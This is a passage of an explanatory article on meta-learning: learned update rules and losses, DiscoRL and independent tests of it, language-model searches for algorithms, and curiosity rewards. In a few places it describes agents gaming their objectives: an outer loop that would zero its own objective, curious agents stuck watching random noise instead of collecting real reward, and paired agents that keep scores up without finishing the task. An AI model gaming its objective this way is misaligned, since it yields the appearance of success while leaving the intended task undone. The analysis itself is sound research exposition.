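# Machines that learn how to learn and set their own training objectives, and the limits on them

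## What it means to learn how to learn and to set one's own objective

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that improve how they learn. An ordinary system gets better at a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, by following a procedure that an engineer wrote and that stays fixed throughout training. A meta-learning system also changes part of that procedure, using experience from many tasks or from a long period of operation. It may learn how large its corrections should be, which score to train on or what to practise next. In the most ambitious designs, the system rewrites its own program.

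Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI Lab IDSIA and at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, has worked on such systems since his 1987 diploma thesis. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) describes the question behind that work as whether people can build self-improving machines limited only by computability and physics. A result is computable if some program that always finishes can produce it, however much time and memory that takes. Much depends on which parts of learning the machine changes and which people keep fixed.

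### Ordinary learning

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, usually written $\theta$. In a neural network these are the strengths of the connections, or weights. Training needs a second function, the loss, which is high for bad parameters and low for good ones. For a digit recogniser the loss might measure how far the model's guesses lie from the right labels. Gradient descent lowers it step by step: find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then move $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction,

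$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

This formula is an update rule, a procedure that turns experience into changes to the parameters, and the loss is its training objective. The number $\eta$ is the step size. Training is slow if $\eta$ is tiny and overshoots if it is large. Someone chooses $\eta$ before training and gradient descent does not adjust it, which makes it a hyperparameter.

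In reinforcement learning nobody supplies right answers. The learner acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A run of situations, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

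Reinforcement learning trains a policy to achieve a high expected return. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function from the data collected so far to a policy. This definition is useful because machines can learn functions, so in principle they can learn a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Two loops

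Let $\eta$ now stand for anything at all about the learning procedure, not just a step size. An inner loop trains a learner under $\eta$ and ends with some parameters $\theta^*(\eta)$. An outer loop looks for the $\eta$ whose results are best:

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta}\; J\big(\theta^*(\eta)\big).$$

$J$ is the meta-objective (if $J$ is a loss, max becomes min). The inner loop works on the examples of one task and the outer loop on the whole set of tasks (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Each task's data is often split as well. In *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018), the inner loop trains on one part and the outer loop scores the result on the other, so memorising the training examples does not improve the score.

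Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, point out that this arrangement is asymmetric, because the inner loop uses $\eta$ but cannot change it while running. They also list what $\eta$ can be, from the starting values of the parameters to the inner loss itself, and what $J$ can measure, such as accuracy on new data, speed of learning or robustness.

A case small enough to do by hand has one parameter and the loss $L_h(\theta) = \tfrac12 h\theta^2$, a parabola with its minimum at $\theta = 0$. The number $h$ sets how steep it is. Take two tasks, $h = 1$ and $h = 4$, start both at $\theta = 1$, and allow one gradient step each, with the same step size for both. The gradient is $h\theta$, so the step lands at $1 - \eta h$ and leaves a loss of $\tfrac12 h(1-\eta h)^2$. As the meta-objective take the sum of the two remaining losses, where smaller is better:

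$$J(\eta) = \tfrac12(1-\eta)^2 + 2(1-4\eta)^2, \qquad J'(\eta) = 65\eta - 17.$$

The derivative is zero at $\eta = 17/65$, about 0.26. With this step size, the loss on the shallow task falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, and on the steep one from 2 to about 0.004.

Alone, the shallow task calls for $\eta = 1$ and the steep one for $\eta = 1/4$; either value finishes its own task in a single step. The compromise lies near 1/4 because the steep task starts with four times the loss and dominates the sum. Had the designer scored each task by the fraction of its starting loss that remains, the best shared step would have been 5/17, about 0.29. So the outer loop found the step size, but a person decided what "best" meant. (The limit of one step matters too. With unlimited steps, every positive $\eta$ below 1/2 brings both tasks to zero in the end, and there is nothing left to learn except speed.)

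A step size of 0.26 can fail on tasks that played no part in choosing it. With $h = 10$, one step moves the parameter from 1 to about −1.6 and raises the loss from 5 to 13. Further steps raise it more, and the same happens for every $h$ above about 7.6. With $h = 0.01$, the step is too small and removes only half a percent of the loss. Tasks with $h$ close to 4 do well only because they resemble one of the two tasks used to choose 0.26. Adding $h = 10$ to the training tasks lowers the best step size to about 0.11, but the two original tasks then end with losses of 0.40 and 0.63, both higher than before.

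Hospedales and colleagues call this failure meta-overfitting and say that it is relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks. Beck and colleagues describe the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, where the learner needs less data on a new task but needs much more data beforehand and is less general afterwards. In their toy example, an agent practises walking to goals on a circle around its starting point. It then finds an unknown goal on that circle within a handful of attempts, while a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. Small choices in the meta-objective also affect the learned behaviour here. If the first few attempts at a new task do not count towards $J$, the outer loop favours riskier exploration than if every attempt counts.

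Beck and colleagues add that meta-learning shifts human effort rather than removing it, since people who used to design algorithms now design training environments. The hand-worked example also leaves a choice for people to make. Calculus gave $\eta$ directly, but a large system would have to find it by gradient descent, and that second descent needs its own step size (in this example, any value above 2/65 diverges). Either a person sets that step size or a third loop learns it, and the third loop needs a step size too.

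### What a system can learn or create for itself

The step size is part of the update rule, the first of four things that a system may learn. A richer learned update rule is a neural network that takes gradients or errors as input and outputs the weight changes directly.

A system may also learn its own loss or reward, which can have the same effect as learning the update rule. If the step size in the example is fixed at 1 and the outer loop instead chooses a multiplier $c$ for the loss, the step lands at $1 - ch$ and the best $c$ is again 17/65. The learner behaves exactly as before, although it could now be described as having learned its own loss.

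A system can also select or invent the tasks it trains on. PowerPlay, a design Schmidhuber published in 2011, repeatedly searches for the simplest problem its current solver cannot solve, then trains on it.

Finally, a system may change its own code. Much of the current work on this concerns agents built on large language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, sorts that work by what changes. Some agents update the model's parameters. Others leave the model alone and edit the scaffold around it (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic), which is usually quicker and easier to undo. Changing code can include all the other kinds of change, because a program that can rewrite every line of itself can rewrite its update rule, its loss and its choice of tasks.

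### Means and ends

"Setting one's own objective" can mean two quite different things, and the multiplier $c$ is an example of the milder one. No person wrote the objective that the inner loop trains on, but $c$ got its value by lowering $J$, which a person did write, so the inner objective is a means of lowering $J$. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) gives a practical reason for keeping the inner and outer objectives separate. The learner must be able to compute the inner objective on new data, whereas the outer one may use information that exists only during training.

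*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes a system by Veeriah and colleagues that goes further in the same direction. Its inner loop learns policies for short stretches of behaviour, and its outer loop learns the reward functions for those stretches, which are in effect subgoals. The system learns these subgoals itself, but they serve an objective it is given.

In the stronger sense, setting one's own objective means changing $J$ itself. Suppose the outer loop could also multiply $J$ by any non-negative number. It would choose zero, because the loss would then be zero, its best possible value, even if $\theta$ had not changed. Judging whether a change to $J$ is an improvement requires some further standard, and that standard then replaces $J$ as the objective.

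Even Schmidhuber's most radical designs do not choose their own final objective. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes a system that can alter the way it alters itself, but treats everything the system does as one task, maximising total reward over its life. A top-level rule that the system cannot modify undoes any self-modification that is not followed by faster reward. The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, but the user defines what counts as useful.

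### Universal languages and the no-limits claim

Schmidhuber (2017), in *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, does not count systems that only adjust a few hyperparameters as true learning to learn, because no step size turns gradient descent into a different method. Hospedales and colleagues do count some of these systems. Schmidhuber wants an initial learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, with instructions that can change the code itself.

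A programming language is universal if it can express every program that any computer can run, given enough memory and time. A small set of instructions is enough. The language in the 1994 technical report has instructions for arithmetic, for copying and comparing numbers, and for jumping to another place in the program, plus a few that raise or lower the probability of choosing a given instruction in future. Python and C are also universal. Such a language can express any computable learning rule, including one that nobody has thought of. It can also express the rule that changes the learning rule. This deals with the regress of loops, because a single program can hold all the levels. But universality does not guarantee that a search will find a good program quickly.

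Schmidhuber's claim that such systems have no real limits has gone through several wordings. In 1993 Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a neural network that can read and change all of its own weights, and so improve its own learning rule, "without any significant theoretical limits". The abstract of the 1994 report, as revised in January 1995, has "without significant theoretical limitations". In the Gödel machine papers the machine can modify itself "without essential limits apart from the limits of computability". The post of 2020 speaks of "the limits of computability and physics", and puts the whole thing as a question. Physics had come up before that, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, where he said that the learners of his 1987 thesis had no computational limits except the ones Gödel identified in 1931 and those of physics. (Kurt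 Gödel proved that any sound formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.)

The exceptions were present from early on and later moved into the headline, so this is mostly not a retreat. The 1993 paper already makes an exception for the time and storage of a finite network. The introduction to the 1995 revision makes one for the finiteness of the hardware, and a footnote there explains that "arbitrary" modifications always means computable ones. Schmidhuber also doesn't hold that self-reference lets a machine go beyond what is computable. On the website Serious Science, he answers the question of whether a Gödel machine is computationally more powerful than a traditional computer with "No, of course not."

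The words "in principle" matter more than the list of exceptions. A system *can in principle become* a better learner if a better learner exists among the programs it could turn into and nothing in its design prevents the change. It *will efficiently become* one if it can do so with the data, time and hardware actually available. Universality nearly establishes the first claim but gives very little support to the second.

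Schmidhuber calls his 1993 paper a thought experiment and describes two drawbacks. Storage grows with the square of the number of connections, so a network with a million connections would need on the order of a trillion stored values. The loss also has unusually many local minima, where every small change to the parameters increases the loss although better parameters exist elsewhere. In the 1994 report, he concedes that universality in general enlarges the search, and that a conventional algorithm with some built-in knowledge will be faster on many toy problems. He writes that in the long run, the ability to exploit whatever regularities the environment has "may outweigh" this handicap.

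A proof that a method is nearly as fast as possible does not guarantee that it is fast enough to use. Marcus Hutter's method is as fast as the fastest program for a problem, up to a factor barely above one and an additive constant. The 2017 slides illustrate how large that constant can be with the equation $n^3 + 10^{1000} = n^3 + O(1)$, where $O(1)$ covers any constant, even $10^{1000}$ steps. The Gödel machine can reduce such constants, but only where it can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

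Ren and colleagues also attribute the historical difficulty to search, since earlier systems had to look through vast spaces of assembly-like code or raw weights. They say language models shrink that space because a system can now propose changes to itself in natural language. Only experiments can support this claim about efficiency.

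## Learning the update rule and the loss function

Most experiments with learned update rules come from reinforcement learning, where hand-written rules involve much guesswork. An agent should increase its return, but it never sees the return of actions it did not take, and it sees the return of those it took only after a delay. Hand-written rules therefore use a value function $v(s)$, which predicts the return from situation $s$. They usually train it by bootstrapping, or correcting one prediction with another. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, temporal-difference learning moves $v(s)$ towards $r + \gamma v(s')$ without waiting for the rest of the trajectory.

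Researchers usually compare learned update rules and loss functions with two hand-designed methods, DQN and PPO. DQN, which DeepMind used in 2015 to train agents to play Atari games, predicts a value for every action and picks the action with the highest value. PPO, from 2017, adjusts the policy directly and limits how far one update can move it.

### From two settings to a whole rule

In 2018 Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver made two numbers in such rules learnable and left the rest of the algorithm as people had written it. One was the discount $\gamma$. The other, $\lambda$, sets how heavily a temporal-difference target relies on real rewards rather than on predictions. Their method differentiates the agent's performance after an update with respect to $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. Researchers call this derivative a meta-gradient, and $J'(\eta)$ in the example with two parabolas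 is also one.

Evolved Policy Gradients, by Rein Houthooft and colleagues at OpenAI in the same year, made the loss itself learnable. A neural network takes in the agent's recent experience and outputs a loss for the agent to minimize. The team trained this network with evolution strategies: they randomly perturbed its weights, trained agents with each variant, and shifted the weights towards the variants whose agents received more reward. MetaGenRL, which Louis Kirsch, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber published in 2020, trained a neural loss with meta-gradients. Many agents in different environments shared one loss, which could then train new agents in environments unlike those. MetaGenRL still needed a conventional value function.

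Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, investigated whether a machine could find a replacement for the value function too. In their method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an agent outputs its policy and a vector $y$ with no preassigned meaning, and a recurrent network determines how to update both. The network's few inputs are the reward, whether the episode has ended, $\gamma$, the probability the agent gave to its action, and $y$ before and after the step (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*). The network developed its own form of bootstrapping from these inputs. Oh and colleagues trained it only on toy environments and were surprised that the learned rule could still teach agents to play Atari games at a "non-trivial" level.

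Discovered Policy Optimisation (2022), by Chris Lu and colleagues, made a much smaller part of the algorithm learnable, which preserved a theoretical guarantee. The method builds on mirror learning, a theory in which each update maximises the policy's expected advantage (how much better an action does than the policy's average) minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. In theory, such updates never make the policy worse, so long as the penalty is never negative and both it and its slope are zero at the old policy. PPO fits this description, with a hand-designed penalty. Lu and colleagues evolved a neural network for the penalty with those conditions built in, then studied its shape and wrote a formula by hand that imitates it.

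### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) develops LPG's idea on a much larger scale. Its agents are neural networks with five outputs. Two are familiar: the policy $\pi(s)$ and the action value $q(s,a)$, which predicts the return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A third, $p(s,a)$, predicts the policy one step after that action. The last two are vectors, $y(s)$ and $z(s,a)$, and nobody specified what they should predict.

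A second network, the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of trajectory, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any episode endings, and produces training targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$ for the agent to move towards. Its main part is an LSTM, a network with a memory that changes at every step. The LSTM processes the stretch backwards, so the target for an early step can depend on what happened later. Another memory persists across updates for the agent's whole life. Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, counts 754,778 parameters in the released network, far fewer than in a language model.

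The agent then performs gradient descent on

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi,\pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + L_{\text{aux}}\big].$$

$L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$ on targets that people chose. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another (a standard function, the softmax, turns the vectors into distributions as well):

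$$D(\hat p, p) = \sum_i \hat p_i \log\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}.$$

The loss $D$ is zero when the policy's output $p$ matches the target $\hat p$. If the network computes $p$ from a list of scores by softmax, the derivative of $D$ with respect to score $i$ is $p_i - \hat p_i$, so the choice of target determines how strongly and in which direction the loss pushes each score. For example, if the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the loss pushes the first score down and the third up, each with strength 0.3, and leaves the second alone.

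A learned loss in the style of Evolved Policy Gradients outputs a single number instead, and the pushes follow from differentiating it. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of notes on the *Nature* article, reports the team's argument that targets are strictly more expressive. Temporal-difference learning itself shows why. Take a situation A that leads to B with reward $r$, and let the episode end after B with reward $r'$. The rule moves the two values by

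$$\Delta v_A = r + \gamma v_B - v_A, \qquad \Delta v_B = r' - v_B.$$

If the updates $\Delta v_A$ and $\Delta v_B$ followed the negative gradient of one loss $L(v_A, v_B)$, then $\Delta v_A$ would change with $v_B$ at the same rate as $\Delta v_B$ changes with $v_A$, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. But the first rate is $\gamma$ and the second is zero, so no scalar loss, differentiated in full, gives temporal-difference learning. Programmers get around this by telling the software to treat $r + \gamma v_B$ as a constant target. A network that outputs targets can do this directly. It can still reproduce the update direction of any smooth loss on the policy's probabilities by using the target $\hat p = p - c\,\nabla L$, where the gradient is taken with respect to the scores and $c$ is small enough.

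The outer loop trains the meta-network's parameters $\eta$ so that agents learning from it earn more. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how the return would change with the agent's parameters, and any policy-gradient method can estimate it. The factor $\nabla_\eta\theta$ measures how those parameters would have differed if the meta-network had been slightly different, so computing it requires differentiating back through the agent's training. Differentiating all the way back to the start of training would take far too much memory, so DiscoRL uses a sliding window of 20 updates.

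Cutting the calculation short introduces a bias. In the example with two parabolas, the best step size was 0.26 because each task allowed only one step. It is 0.32 with two steps and 0.39 with 20, and it approaches 0.4 as the number of steps grows. Twenty steps are almost enough because they nearly finish the task. A DiscoRL agent trains for much longer, for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million environment steps according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). The window moves along as training proceeds, so late updates count too, but a change to the rule that helps only after thousands of updates gets little or no credit.

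When an agent's lifetime ends, a new agent with random weights replaces it. Without these resets, the population would soon contain only experienced agents, and the meta-network would get no more training on how to update new ones.

### Results on games

The first rule, Disco57, was learned on the 57 Atari games of a standard benchmark. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Agents trained with Disco57 on those games reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86, higher than every earlier published rule in the team's comparison. Those earlier rules include MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game and takes longer to run.

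The rule was discovered on these same games, so results on other games are better evidence that it generalizes. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods in the comparison. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game, and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a long and intricate dungeon game. It did so without the hand-made subtasks that NetHack entries often use. Oh and colleagues report that the rule also works for agents with many more parameters than those used to discover it.

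The best Atari rule appeared after roughly 600 million steps per game. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* compares that with three full experiments on each game, which is much less work than years of research by people. It still took a lot of computation, since Disco57 needed 128 agents and 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 cores for 64 hours.

For Disco103, the team added ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30, bringing the total to 103 environments. Its Atari score was about the same, and it did better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. On benchmarks not used to train either rule, it reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A rule learned from grid worlds was weak on Atari. Both results suggest that the choice of environments matters a great deal. However, the step from 57 to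 103 environments does not isolate the effect of variety, because Disco103 also used nearly twice the computing time, with 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours.

The predictions $y$ and $z$ often spike shortly before large rewards, and they contain information about how random the policy will soon be. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value do. When the researchers disturbed the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed strongly, so the learned rule used a kind of bootstrapping, as LPG did. Nobody has yet fully explained what each number represents.

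People still chose the five outputs, the Kullback–Leibler loss, the method for training the meta-network and the games. Choosing the games also set the scores that make up the return. The return is the meta-objective, so the learned targets are only a means of raising it. The target for $q$ is also conventional, including its numerical format. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes how the agent compresses each value and spreads it over 601 bins from −300 to 300. The largest value these bins can represent is about 59,000 before compression, and the system clips anything above that.

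### Independent tests of the rule

Luo tested the released Disco103 on a series of small tasks to learn what its lifelong memory does. In Catch, where a paddle must meet a falling ball, he multiplied all the rewards by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. With the memory working, the rule scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect play, at every factor he tried. With the memory reset to zero after each update, it scored that high only at factors of 1 and above. The memory therefore helps the rule work with very small rewards, at least in Catch, though in a small version of Breakout the rule worked at every reward scale without it.

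Old memory can also do harm. Luo took a memory from agents trained with rewards a thousand times the usual size and gave it to new agents whose rewards were a thousandth of the usual size. The new agents scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo held it fixed.

Luo also tested adaptation by reversing the effect of the actions midway through training and measuring the area under each method's recovery curve. Disco103 at first looked much better than DQN, leading by 0.516. But both methods learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and the buffers differed in size. With equal buffers, Disco103 trailed by 0.090, and when Luo emptied the buffers at the moment of the reversal, it trailed by 0.315. So the original lead came from how fast stale data left the buffer, and is not evidence in favour of the learned rule.

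Gaspard ran the discovery procedure on a small budget, using randomly generated games. In each game, a random neural network determines how 32 numbers change in response to four possible actions, and other random networks supply the reward. He kept sixteen games on which a variant of DQN could learn something beyond fixed action patterns, then trained a new rule, GREMLIN, on them for 224.8 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57's best rule. On all 26 test games, new agents learned better with GREMLIN than with its untrained starting point. GREMLIN did worse than DQN on all six test games designed by people. In Acrobot, where an agent must swing up a two-jointed arm, GREMLIN averaged −227 after 4 million steps and DQN averaged −82 (higher is better).

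In the same experiment, Gaspard ran Disco103 for comparison. It beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest but lost to it on Acrobot, LunarLander, Breakout and Space Invaders. His agents were small networks that received the console's memory contents instead of images, and each trained for 4 million steps. Disco103 came from agents that learned from pixels and trained for much longer. No learning rule can be best on every conceivable task, but these losses may be the meta-overfitting of the parabola example at full scale. Other explanations are possible because the experiment used five agents per game and one learning rate for all the learned rules.

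### Searching over readable programs

A rule stored in 754,778 weights is hard to inspect, so some researchers search for rules written as formulas or code, which people can read and sometimes prove things about.

In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google searched for loss functions represented as graphs. Each node is an input or an operation, such as adding two values or taking a maximum, and the graph computes the loss. The search changes a node at random, trains agents with the new loss on a few small tasks, and keeps losses that do well. Starting from nothing, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Starting from DQN, it found a loss that adds a tenth of the predicted value to the squared temporal-difference error. DQN is known to predict values that are too high, and the extra term discourages high predictions.

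Random changes to programs mostly produce bad programs, so this kind of search needs many trials. Goldie and colleagues point to Lion, a formula for updating weights in supervised learning. Finding it required testing some 30,000 functions in a single run, even though the search began from hand-written ones. Each trial takes more computation in reinforcement learning because every candidate needs a simulated environment. DiscoPOP, published in 2024 by Chris Lu and colleagues, used a language model to make better guesses in a search for a loss function for training language models on human preferences. The model writes a loss function as code, receives its score, and writes another based on all the scores so far. Systems of this kind typically test tens of candidates.

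*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) lets the language model rewrite the entire update rule, including any extra networks or stored quantities it needs. The agent's architecture, the optimiser and the outer training loop stay the same. Language models have been trained on the textbook algorithms, so during the search the researchers banned temporal-difference errors, bootstrapped values and actor-critic methods, in which a learned value guides the policy.

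The search keeps several separate populations of rules. To make a new rule, the model either rewrites one coherent component of an existing rule or combines two rules, preferably ones whose code differs. Each candidate then trains agents from scratch five times on each of five control tasks. Its fitness is the average over tasks of the best return it reached, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A candidate whose fitness is at least the average of its population replaces one of that population's weakest members. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 processors, so ten generations took about 1,200 processor-hours.

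The best rules ended with fitness between 0.65 and 0.69 when GPT-5.2 proposed the changes, and between 0.37 and 0.47 when Claude 4.5 Opus did. After the search, Sygkounas and colleagues had a language model suggest ranges for the constants in the best rules, then chose the final values through random trials within those ranges. They call the resulting algorithms competitive with PPO, DQN and two other standard methods. This is a respectable result given what they had ruled out, but their fitness measure is generous because it uses the best point in each training run. A rule that learns well and then collapses scores the same as one that stays good.

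Goldie and colleagues tested several ways of searching for different kinds of learned components, including the penalty from mirror learning, LPG, and OPEN, a learned optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. For each component, they compared a neural network trained by evolution or meta-gradients with up to four alternatives. Two of these train a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first (distillation). A third fits a formula to the first network's outputs, and the fourth prompts a language model to write code, as in DiscoPOP.

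The language model's proposals for the mirror-learning penalty did worst on the training environments and best on new ones, because the model started from PPO, which already works in many environments, and stayed close to it. The language model did best everywhere on a simple optimiser with few inputs. It failed badly on the version of OPEN without memory, which takes a dozen kinds of input, and many of its programs would not run. On the version with memory, it did better than the neural network on new environments, with a program nearly identical to Adam, the standard optimiser it had started from. Goldie and colleagues could not try the language model on LPG, because LPG had no hand-written counterpart to start from.

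Fitting a formula to a network rarely helped and failed when there were many inputs. Distillation into a network of the same size took little compute and sometimes made a rule more general. Goldie and colleagues recommend language models when a good starting algorithm exists and the inputs are easy to understand, and neural networks for rules with many inputs.

They trained each rule only once, and their language model was o3-mini, a small model from early 2025. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus in the later experiment suggests that such results depend heavily on which model makes the proposals, so the failure on OPEN may not last. The tendency to stay close to known algorithms may be harder to overcome. Sygkounas and colleagues countered it with an explicit ban, so people again decided where to search.

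### When other learners share the environment

Every environment used to discover Disco103 had a single learning agent. The games could be random or difficult, but they did not adapt to the agent's updates. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested what happens when a teammate or opponent is learning at the same time. Their main baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

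They first ran three simple games of chasing, spreading out and deceiving, each with eight random seeds. Disco103 had a lower average return than MAPPO in all 24 comparisons. The researchers then studied a navigation task in which two agents must each reach a landmark. Either agent could have raised the team's score, so they saved the learner under test and its partner before and after training and scored all four pairings. After about 131,000 steps, the team under Disco103 had gained 1.07 points. But when the trained learner was paired with the untrained partner, the team scored 0.12 points lower than before training. All of the team's progress therefore came from the partner and from habits that worked only for the trained pair.

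With training extended to 1.05 million steps, Disco103's team return overtook MAPPO's, 1.83 against 1.74, and was also slightly higher with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li present this as a reversal of the early ranking, but MAPPO's teams finished the task far more often. Both agents were at their landmarks in 95% of episodes under MAPPO and 68% under Disco103. With unfamiliar partners the figures were 95% and 46%. The return increases as agents get closer to the landmarks, and Disco103's agents had settled into compromises that kept distances short without completing the task. Training with a partner that learned from separate experience raised Disco103's completion rate with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56%, still far below MAPPO's.

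In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, the learned rule Disco103 did not teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but it harmed their play with such partners less than MAPPO did. Agents with random weights scored higher with the same unfamiliar partners than agents trained by either method. Training lowered that score by 3.4 points under Disco103 and by 9.8 under MAPPO. After training, Disco103 scored 2.8 with the partner it had trained with and 10.0 with unfamiliar ones, while MAPPO scored 18.5 and 3.0. MAPPO's cooks had developed fixed routes and blocked unfamiliar partners in 28% of all time steps.

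Part of the explanation lies in the meta-gradient. With a partner present, the chain rule has an additional path. If $F'$ and $P'$ are the learner and its partner after their next updates, and $J$ is the learner's score, then

$$\nabla_\eta J = (\nabla_\eta F')(\nabla_{F'} J) + (\nabla_\eta F)(\nabla_F P')(\nabla_{P'} J).$$

The second term describes how the learner's behaviour changes what its partner learns, and how that affects the learner's score. The term is zero in a single-agent game, so the discovery of Disco103 could not have shaped the rule to exploit it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because MAPPO also ignores the term. Luo and Li also found that one of the rule's auxiliary predictions became almost uniform, and so nearly uninformative, when partners kept changing. But removing that prediction's loss made the results worse, because the policy then lost its randomness too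 early.

They tried to repair the rule by meta-training it for 512 more updates with a learning partner, over a single short lifetime. In navigation, the released rule still gained more with unfamiliar partners (0.10 points) than the adapted rule did (0.04), although the uncertainty is large.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a rule trained from the outset for games with other players, where an agent can benefit by influencing what its opponent learns. After each match, a small recurrent network takes in the agent's own experience and payoff table. For each of five states, it outputs the change in the log-odds of choosing one action over the other. The method also runs the network with the two action labels swapped and averages the results, so the labels cannot affect the update. The meta-training includes opponents that try to exploit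 the rule. The problem is far smaller than Disco103's, with two actions and five states instead of a screen of pixels.

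## Curiosity rewards and self-invented tasks

DiscoRL's agents learn from targets that no person wrote, but people chose the games and supplied the scores. Other systems compute their own rewards, called intrinsic rewards, or make up the tasks they practise on. The original purpose of intrinsic rewards was to help agents learn when other rewards are rare. A maze with a single prize at the end gives an untrained agent no reward for thousands of steps, so the agent has nothing to learn from. An intrinsic reward can give it feedback during those steps.

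### Reward for prediction error

In 1990 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for whatever it fails to predict. The agent has a controller, which chooses actions, and a world model $M$, which predicts the next observation. If the agent observes $x_t$, takes action $a_t$ and then observes $x_{t+1}$, the simplest version of the reward is the model's squared error:

$$r_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - M(x_t, a_t)\rVert^2.$$

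The controller is rewarded for the model's prediction error, which the model's training reduces. The controller therefore seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. Once the model has learned them, the reward disappears and the controller moves on, a stage Schmidhuber called boredom.

The scheme fails where nothing can be learned. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that in a partly random environment the controller will settle on the random parts, because the model never stops making errors there. A fair coin shows how this happens. Let $x$ be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the model predict a number $p$. The expected squared error is

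$$\mathbb{E}[(x-p)^2] = \tfrac14 + (p-\tfrac12)^2.$$

The best prediction is $p = \tfrac12$, which still leaves an error of 0.25, so the coin pays the agent 0.25 per toss forever.

Suppose instead that the model watches a lamp that is always on ($x = 1$), starting at $p = \tfrac12$, and each look closes a tenth of the gap between prediction and truth. The squared error starts at 0.25 and shrinks to 81% of its previous value with each look, so the total reward from the lamp is $0.25/0.19$, or about 1.32, which is less than the reward from six coin tosses.

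An agent rewarded for curiosity can get stuck watching random noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that keeps watching a screen full of static. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reproduces it in a tiny world with one real reward and a "watch TV" action that moves the agent at random between two states. When the curiosity bonus was weighted 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and never collected the real reward.

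### Reward for learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to pay for the *fall* in error. A second network, $C$, estimates how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. After each observation both networks learn, and the reward is the old estimate minus the new one:

$$r_t = C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}.$$

If $C$ tracks the expected error accurately, the lamp now gives a reward of 0.0475 for the first look and less for each later one. These rewards add up to 0.25, the entire starting error. The coin gives no reward if the model starts at $p = \tfrac12$. If the model starts at 0.9, the coin gives a total reward of 0.16 as $p$ drifts down to $\tfrac12$, and nothing after that. The total reward from any source of data is its starting error minus its final error, so no source can give unlimited reward.

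A learner can't reliably measure its progress on the observation it has just learned from. If the coin lands heads, the model moves from 0.5 to 0.55 by the same rule as before. Its error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, the same apparent progress as from the first look at the lamp. But the model has become slightly worse, because its expected error on the next toss has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525. A learner that measured progress this way would record false progress on every toss. It needs an estimate averaged over many observations, which a slowly learning $C$ can provide.

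Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, tested the old and new models on the same data instead, namely everything the agent has observed so far. In this version the model compresses the agent's history $h$, and the reward is the number of bits it saves by learning:

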